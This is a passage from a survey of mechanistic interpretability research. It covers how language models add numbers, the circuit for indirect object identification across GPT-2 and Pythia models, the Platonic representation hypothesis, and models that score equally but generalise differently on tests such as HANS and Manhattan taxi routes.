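
### The number helix and the proposed Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models represent single numbers. In GPT-J, they found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a direction in which the numbers from 0 to 99 increase almost in a straight line. They combined these into one formula:

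helix(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

B(a) contains nine values, one for the straight line and two for each period T. C is a matrix, fitted to the model, that turns these nine values into the thousands of values in the residual stream. With one period, the numbers would lie on a corkscrew, hence the name "helix". On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same angle, but the straight-line value distinguishes them. The period of 2 records only whether a number is odd or even. The periods in B(a) match the decimal system, unlike the arbitrary-looking frequencies, such as 17, that the modular networks learned.

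To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and then replaced the model's activity for that number. Inserting the real activity from the original sum raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.34. Activity computed from the helix formula raised it by 7.21. Activity rebuilt from the nine directions that captured the most variation raised it by only 6.13, and a polynomial with equally many terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect. These results suggest that the helix formula captures most of the information about the number that the model uses for addition.

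Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own positions.
2. A small number of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b.
4. The MLP blocks in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

On the circle with period 10, 36 and 59 are at positions 6 and 9, which add up to 15 steps and end at position 5. On the circle with period 100, they add up to 95 steps and end at position 95. At some layers, the nine-value helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the activity at the last token position better than the 27 directions with the most variation did.

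Individual neurons fit this account fairly well. GPT-J needed only about 1% of its neurons to answer 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons are periodic in a, b and a + b, most often with periods close to 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 mainly receive waves in a and b, while those in later layers mainly receive waves in a + b.

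The researchers suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the Clock to turn the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, but they could not isolate that calculation. This gap matters because the Clock and the Pizza differ at that step. Both procedures end with waves in a + b, so finding such waves does not show which procedure produced them. The evidence therefore supports addition on circles more strongly than it supports the Clock in particular.

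The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for a + b accounts for less of the activity at the last position. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified algorithm, possibly because of its gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. They also say the Clock could be one of several methods working in parallel.

A model could in principle add with the straight line alone, but small errors in position are enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96. The shorter circles separate such neighbours clearly. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and added positions along it. The line explained 99.7% of the variance, but this method got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

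### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account of addition, this time in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The Anthropic researchers trained a more readable stand-in for the model's MLP blocks, built from 30 million units called features. They traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

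"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the model it studied computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. The last-digit path includes a feature that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a fairly loose estimate of the size is enough to settle on 95.

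This mechanism differs from both the lookup table and the carry rule in the opening example. Claude has something like the carry program's table of single-digit sums, but it uses an estimate of the total instead of carrying a 1. However, when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That description may have come from people's written explanations of sums, which usually follow the school method. A model's account of how it got an answer is therefore poor evidence about which realizer it used.

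Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside written sums, including in an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model correctly predicted the volume's publication year, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but they also supplied the intermediate 9 used to reach 27.

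GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the model handling size and last digit separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly ten too low and 27.9% were exactly ten too high. Failing to carry would make answers ten too low on sums whose final digits add up to ten or more. GPT-J's low answers were no more common on those sums, so missed carries do not explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last step, where the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers ten above and ten below the answer also get high logits. A poor estimate of size combined with a correct last digit would produce the same errors, so the errors alone are not enough to distinguish between the two descriptions.

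### One mechanism at two levels of description

The two accounts from the opening of this debate differ in more than their conclusions:

| | Bag of heuristics | Number helix |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied most closely | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J |
| Operations | All four basic operations | Mainly addition |
| Range of the two numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | The sum alone | The sum after a short instruction |
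| Addition accuracy, GPT-J | 23% | 80.5% |
| Addition accuracy, Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 77.2% |
| Addition accuracy, Llama | 97% (Llama 3 8B) | 98.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| What the researchers described | Inputs that activate single neurons | Shape of the number representations |

Whether GPT-J can add depends heavily on the test. Only about one pair in nine from the wider range has both numbers below 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. They also got much better results after adding the instruction. The papers may therefore disagree partly because they looked at different sums and partly because they concentrated on different models.

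Much of the remaining disagreement is a difference in vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues list an addition neuron in layer 31 that responds to results with a 6 in the tens place. The number tokens it promotes most include 63, 163, 263, 363, 663 and 963. They describe this as a rule about a digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a wave with period 100. Another neuron responds when both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which is a pattern with period 5.

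Such neurons are common. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the heuristic classification to neurons that Llama 3 8B uses for addition in plain sums, word problems and Python code alike. For plain sums, 808 of these neurons matched a rule about the digits of the result, 596 matched a rule about its remainder, and 387 matched a rule about its range, with some matching more than one. Most digit and remainder rules describe repeating patterns, so the two largest groups are mostly what the helix account would predict.

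*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that both descriptions can apply to one mechanism. When Llama 3.1 8B is asked "What month is six months after August?", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and could in principle move six places round it. When the researchers transferred the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14.

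This two-stage method explains some of the model's mistakes, because the model often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. For month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the same transfer still produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other MLP neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, every neuron's output acts like an arrow on a circle, and the arrows add up to one that points to the remainder when the correct sum is divided by the group's period. For 18 + 4, the circles with periods 5, 10 and 20 all indicate a remainder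 of 2, and the circle with period 2 indicates an even number.

One of these neurons is active when an even and an odd number add up to an odd one, and another is active when the sum is even. Silencing just these two moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, which have the opposite parity. This effect could equally be described as losing a vote among heuristics or losing a circle used by a single algorithm.

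The transfers from month questions also produced an "echo", in which the model favoured 114 as well as 14. All six periods divide 100, so numbers that are 100 apart have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it reasons about months.

Llama's gated neurons may supply the multiplication that a Clock needs. Each neuron multiplies two signals. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, roughly 17 of the 28 neurons had one signal that responded to the first number and another that responded to the second. But in ordinary addition, both signals in all 28 neurons responded to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to have found the trigonometric identities that the Clock uses, so this part of the mechanism remains open.

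The helix does not account for all of the bag of heuristics. One neuron listed by Nikankin and colleagues most strongly promotes the numbers from 250 to 259, with no similar peak at 150 or 350. Waves with periods up to 100 cannot produce that pattern without the helix's linear component or a wave with a longer period. The helix also does less well beyond addition and subtraction. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried it on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it did worse than the general-purpose fit it had beaten on addition. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Even within one model, "arithmetic" therefore seems to cover a more varied set of mechanisms than "addition" does.

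### Whether a set of heuristics can be an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues contrast the bag of heuristics with a robust algorithm, partly because the models make mistakes. But mistakes don't rule out an algorithm, since a model can carry out a sound procedure inaccurately. Marr used "algorithm" to mean a procedure with steps and representations. A model that finds a remainder on each of several circles and chooses the number that fits them all is following an algorithm in this sense. A collection of unrelated rules that happened to cover the tested sums would not qualify.

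A study of a related task shows how hard it is to distinguish heuristics from a single algorithm. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to metres and compare them, or it could compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the results.

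Combining the number and unit comparisons can give an exact result. On a logarithmic scale, where each step of 1 means a factor of ten, 110 exceeds 1.2 by about 1.96, and a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2. The unit difference is larger by 0.04, so 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm. The method becomes unreliable only if the model represents each comparison roughly, such as "the left number is larger" and "the right unit is larger", because those two cues cancel out here.

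Sasaki and colleagues found signs of the rough version in Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer when comparing two metric lengths. When the lengths were nearly equal, the true difference between them explained only 2% of the variation in preference, while which number was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76%. Accuracy also fell sharply for these pairs. In a separate experiment, changing the model's internal values for the number difference and the unit difference steered its answers better than changing its values for the two converted lengths.

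The predictions suggest that the cues are coarse. The interventions suggest that the model compares numbers and units separately, but the researchers scored them against a rule that adds the two differences exactly, so the results would also fit an exact algorithm that takes the two differences and then adds them. Sasaki and colleagues also define a heuristic differently from Nikankin and colleagues, as a cue that sometimes gives the wrong answer if used alone, whatever the individual neurons do. By that definition, the last digit of a sum is a heuristic, although it is also part of an exact method when combined with a good enough estimate of the sum's size.

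Naganna and colleagues' results are another reason not to treat each neuron's rule as a fixed part of the mechanism. In Llama 3 8B, only 53.9% of the addition neurons shared by the three formats received exactly the same set of rule types in all three. The average across the four operations was 30.6%. Partial overlap was much higher and well above chance, so the neurons' roles are not arbitrary, but a label such as "responds to this range" partly describes how a neuron behaves in one kind of prompt.

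The same researchers took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit for both formats and that the failures come from differences in its activity. The experiment shows that later parts of the model can use the transferred activity. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because activity from a successful run on the same numbers may already contain the right answer.

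For small sums, the neurons in the bag of heuristics most plausibly carry out much of the computation that the helix describes at a coarser level. The evidence is strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, and nobody has shown the same link neuron by neuron in GPT-J. Similar number representations are not enough to establish this link. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that repeating waves appear in the number representations of many language models, but that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in what those representations allow them to do. In models trained only to add, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether the waves appeared. When each number was a single token, more than one strategy was possible.

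### Written steps and calculators

All this research concerns answers that a model gives immediately. Current models can also write out their working or call a calculator, and a model that uses either method can be described as able to add.

Ben Slama and Armetta (2026), in *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to multiply by writing out each step. They first taught it separate subtasks, such as multiplying two digits, adding the carried digit and attaching a digit to the left of a number. For 5847 × 2, the model should write that 7 × 2 is 14, put down 4 and carry 1, then write that 4 × 2 is 8, add the carried 1 and put down 9, and continue until it reaches 11,694. The model uses the text it has written as its working memory. They report that this training significantly improved the model's ability to carry out algorithms and generalise.

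Written addition works the same way, with digit sums instead of digit products. A model that adds like this really does use the school method that Claude described. It must still compute each small step, such as 8 + 1, internally, so one realizer contains another. The written steps also let the model add numbers too long for a single token, because it handles only a few digits at a time.

When a model uses a calculator, the addition takes place outside the network. The model has to identify when a sum is needed, pass on the right numbers and copy the result into its answer. Ben Slama and Armetta tried this for multiplication as well, and found that accuracy was often perfect on simple tasks but that the model had difficulty when one call depended on another. They also point out that the model does not learn the procedure itself.

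These routes should fail in different ways. Silencing the 28 addition neurons makes most of Llama's immediate answers wrong. It could also make written working fail by causing mistakes in the small sums, but it need not affect a calculator call if the model can still copy the numbers correctly. A model that can choose between the routes may therefore realize the ability to add in several ways, and its test score will depend partly on whether written working and tools are allowed.

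## Completing a sentence with the right name: mechanisms across model sizes and families

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A model can solve it by finding the name that has appeared only once. Researchers have worked out the mechanism in several models of different sizes, and most of these models use the same main steps.

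### The circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this kind. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a gap of that size makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that lets a change reach only chosen later components. They replaced a head's output with its output from a sentence containing three unrelated names, starting with the heads that affect the logits directly and working backwards. In the order in which the model runs them, the main steps are:

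1. **Detecting the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads reach the same position indirectly. An earlier head has recorded, at the word "and", that "John" came just before it, and the induction heads look for that record when "John" appears again.
2. **Suppressing it.** At the final "to", inhibition heads pick up this information and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John". They pass on both the name and its position, and the position has the larger effect.
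3. **Copying the other name.** Name-mover heads raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. With "John" suppressed, they attend mostly to "Mary".

The circuit also contains two negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. In GPT-2 small they attend to the right name, so they make the model less likely to give it. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads reduce the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

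If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. A system that tracked who was giving something to whom should not fail on the first version, so "can identify the indirect object" overstates what this circuit does.

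The circuit kept 87% of the logit gap when Wang and colleagues set every head outside it to its average activity. Their account is still incomplete, because removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the whole model very differently, and they did not work out what the MLP blocks contribute.

### Backup heads

When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Before the knockout, four of the eight most influential backups behaved much like ordinary name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names, one mostly copied the first "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses.

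Wang and colleagues suspected that this comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar compensation in factual recall, where disabling one attention layer made another contribute more. This compensation is puzzling because nobody disables a model's layers in ordinary use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure it. If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

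In the copying step, the four backup heads that resemble name movers are closer to spare copies than to a different mechanism. The detection step is a better example of multiple realizability within a single model, because duplicate-token heads match the name directly, induction heads use the word that follows it, and both are active in the undamaged model.

### Larger models and a second family

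Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on the larger GPT-2 medium and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described. The main difference was in the negative name mover. In GPT-2 medium, it attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which helps the model choose the correct name. It was the most important single head acting directly on the answer.

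They also found that GPT-2 medium uses much of this circuit for another task, naming the colour of one of three objects in a list. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, so one mechanism can serve two capabilities. By comparison, the name circuit contained only 3 of the 18 components that the model uses to pick a year later than a given one. On the colour task, the inhibition heads and the negative name mover gave no useful signal. When the researchers forced these heads to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

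In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of open models with versions saved throughout training. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, did not learn the task. The researchers found the same steps of detecting, suppressing and copying in the models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training text and stopped being one at about 30 billion, when other heads took its place. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step came from the known types of head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer, and it didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles. This is good evidence that the algorithm persists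 when the heads that carry it out change, though the unexplained part of the effect could still differ.

The circuits compare as follows:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia-160m | Larger Pythia models, to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that detect the repeat | Duplicate-token and induction | Duplicate-token and induction | Induction only | Duplicate-token and induction |
| Inhibition and name-mover heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
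| Name that the negative heads demote | The right one | The repeated one | The repeated one | The repeated one |
| Effect on the answer | Harmful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |

Tigges and colleagues call Pythia's negative heads copy-suppression heads. Both names already have high logits when these heads act, and the heads lower the logit of the name that has appeared more often, without using the inhibition heads' signal. The negative head in GPT-2 medium also gets its input mostly from different heads than the name movers do.

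In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) summarise this research as showing that the two GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia uses another. Their own measure of shared algorithms mostly separates the two families. But on the clearest reported difference, GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small. The evidence fits the view that the models share a three-step core, with variations that do not match the split between families.

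The circuit also varies between prompts within one model, according to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). In GPT-2 it depends strongly on which of the two people the sentence names first, and in Pythia more on the wording. *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the copying is less concentrated in Gemma-3-4B, a newer Google model, where the strongest name-moving head accounted for only 27% of the effect.

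The mechanism differs most in Mamba, which updates a running hidden state instead of using attention as transformers do. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a Mamba model with 370 million weights that shifts information about each name one position forward and performs the key operations in the hidden state of its 39th layer. Much of the agreement between GPT-2 and Pythia may therefore come from their shared architecture.

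### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the much broader claim that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, and the shadows correspond to pictures and text.

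They give three reasons to expect this: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. Tigges and colleagues, by contrast, think complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms than simple ones. Both could be right, because a single hard task may have many solutions while few representations suit hundreds of tasks at once.

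Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Some training methods teach a network to make the similarity of two items reflect how often they occur together:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Two things that occur together four times as often as chance predicts get a similarity of log 4 plus the constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures and descriptions would have the same co-occurrence statistics, and the two kinds of model would learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly apply to real captions, which leave things out.

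Their main measure uses about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, it lists the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second. By this measure, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks agreed more with each other.

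The highest score between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Two unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with major differences.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a model's size can inflate similarity scores. On some measures, wider networks look more alike by chance. Deeper networks score higher because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeated the whole comparison after each shuffle, and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

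They applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. For one common measure that uses the strengths of all the similarities, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this comparison had mixed up two questions. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while the measures that lost their trend are global and depend on distances. The paper introduced a global measure that ignores distances. It connects all of a model's items into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on this measure also rose with capability after the correction,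 but the trend weakened when the shared links had to match in length. The convergence therefore extends beyond close neighbours, but it concerns which items are connected much more than how far apart they are.

The captions affect the results too. *Back into Plato's Cave* (April 2026) reports that the original trend does not continue in recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026) reports that the trend does continue if the captions are clean and informative. Both papers report that a language model and a vision model agree less than two models of the same kind do.

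Part of that gap comes from the measurement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) notes that a single caption mentions only part of a scene, so even models that represented the scene identically would not get a perfect score. Missing caption detail is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because in *Back into Plato's Cave* the benefit of richer captions levelled off while agreement was still lower than between models of the same kind.

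*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical part of the hypothesis. It argues that the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, whether or not they are approaching reality itself. If the weaker claim is true, some findings about one model would still help us understand another.

### Similar representations and different procedures

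Two models could have perfectly matching representations and still use different procedures. The neighbour score compares how two networks arrange items at one layer in each, but a procedure also includes what happens between layers. A Clock network and a Pizza network could place numbers on the same circles, and so get a perfect score at that stage, but combine the numbers differently. Llama 3.1 8B represents months on a circle but answers questions about them by ordinary addition.

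In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) showed mathematically that simple networks with two layers of weights can compute the same function with different hidden representations, and vice versa. Suppose that one network's first layer produces a hidden value ten times as large as another's, and its second layer divides that value by ten. The outputs are identical, but the distances between hidden representations differ between the two networks. Two networks with the same first layer but different second layers have identical hidden representations and different outputs.

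Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less of this freedom if their outputs must be robust to small random changes to the weights. Such networks have to use task-specific representations. Convergence might therefore partly reflect a need for robustness, in addition to the need for correct answers.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. This seems to contradict the point above, but the paper defines the terms differently. Two representations are similar if each preserves the information needed to reconstruct the input, and "function" means the tasks that this information supports. Two models could be similar in this sense and still use the information differently. Given the same information about names and positions, one model could find "Mary" by suppressing "John",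 as GPT-2 does, and another by directing attention straight to "Mary".

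## Equal scores that separate on new inputs: sentence inference, route maps and number formats

Two models that find "Mary" by different mechanisms give the same answer to an ordinary sentence. The difference in mechanism matters for predicting their answers only if those answers differ on some other input. Researchers have found such inputs for several groups of models with nearly equal scores, and in some cases have traced the differing answers to something inside the models.

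### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an early case. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on natural language inference. In this task, the model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 copies started from the same BERT weights and differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

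Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On average, any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic set with many sentence pairs in which matching words are misleading. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but does not imply it. A model that answers yes whenever the words match would score 0% on pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped. The copies scored between 0% and 66% on these pairs, with an average of 19%, below the 50% that guessing would give.

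The copies performed fairly consistently on five of HANS's six broad categories. Even within the sixth, they all failed on passive sentences where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The best copy got only 4% right on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Yet every copy got at least 99% right on passive sentences where the second sentence does follow. Someone who tested only those would conclude that BERT understands the passive, but answering "yes" whenever the words match produces both results.

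Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for signs of these strategies in the weights of the same 100 copies. They blended pairs of copies by averaging their weights in various proportions. The blends worked on the ordinary test when both copies did well on the word-overlap items or both did badly, but had much higher error when one did well and the other did badly. The copies therefore fell into two clusters. Those in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar but often used a different shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. By that rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

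In a similar experiment on recognising paraphrases, models near the boundary sometimes moved towards the better cluster with more training, but models deep inside either cluster stayed there. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the models by HANS score and dividing them by cluster as essentially equivalent, but the two divisions match less closely in the original results. Copies near the boundary behaved partly like the other cluster, and the two clusters also differed somewhat on the ordinary test. Nobody identified circuits in these experiments, so the evidence for two strategies comes from error patterns and the weights as a whole.

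### Random seeds in later language models

McCoy and colleagues varied only the last stage of training, but later researchers have varied the seed from the start. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new training runs of the Pythia models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds give to the next token. Agreement rose sharply early in training, fell, and then slowly recovered, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. It was also higher on common words than on rare ones. Greater size therefore seems to reduce the effect of the seed on ordinary text, but whether it does so on unusual inputs remains open.

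*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests models on adding numbers longer than those in their training data. The training runs split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. As the models get wider or deeper, the average score rises gradually, but the most common score jumps abruptly at a certain size. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see what looked like a sudden new ability, when the change was in the probability that a given random seed would lead to success.

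In the closest successor to the BERT experiment, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Yang and Park built an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. They trained 278 small transformers, identical except for the seed, on statements such as the distance between two cities. The cities appeared only as code names, so a model could learn the map only from these relations. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities from the two regions.

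The models' losses before fine-tuning were all within a 5% band, but their best accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most of the models (216) did not generalise to mixed questions at all by the researchers' criterion. Loss was a poor predictor of which models would generalise, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 best. Accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind was little better, since the median model got 89% of those right.

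Yang and Park also tested what caused the difference. They trained two poor models to match a good model's internal activity on ordinary text, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the same two models to match the good model's outputs, accuracy stayed at about 7%, even though the models' next-token predictions moved closer to the good model's. In Pythia-160M, matching the internal activity of a better run's deep layers raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 25.6% to 40.3%. This is stronger evidence than the BERT clusters provide, because the researchers changed the models' internal activity and their behaviour changed with it.

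### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Models with equal scores can differ even more when their training data differ than when only their seeds do. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a compass direction for every move. One model learned from shortest paths, a second from shortest paths with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of start and destination, all three produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The first model found the true shortest path in 97% of cases.

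Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and is played until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They therefore proposed two stricter tests, compression and distinction. Under compression, a model should accept the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination ahead. Under distinction, it should accept different continuations after routes that lead to different situations. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1 on compression and found only 20% of the continuations that should tell two situations apart. The random-walk model scored 0.50 on compression and found nearly all of those continuations.

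In the detour test, a random legal move replaces the model's own choice with some fixed probability at each step, and the model must still reach the destination. The share of valid routes was as follows:

| Training journeys | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

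Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. The map contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets, and they concluded that even this model was far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined that model's internal activity and disagreed. They could identify the current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to indicate a different intersection, the model's next move usually suited the new one. The model's map was good, but its tracking of position on the map sometimes failed. Late in a long journey, with the destination still far off, the signal for the current intersection weakened and signals for other intersections interfered with it. In all 146 pairs of routes that they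 inspected, including 94 that failed the compression test, the model correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, and the failures occurred later, in the continuations.

In a test of long routes, strengthening the position signal cut the number of journeys with illegal moves by about two-thirds. It raised success in a severe detour test only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so much of that weakness remains. Still, the reconstructed map was misleading about what the model contained.

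The two shortest-path models lack most of the map, since the same 90% criterion held for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. All three models, however, contain what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, an internal direction towards the destination that steers the choice of moves. The random-walk model therefore had both a map and a compass, while the other two reached nearly the same route scores with a compass and very little map. That would explain why a few forced turns made those two fail. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the model trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-walk model, although it had about a third as many training journeys.

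### Othello boards and planetary orbits

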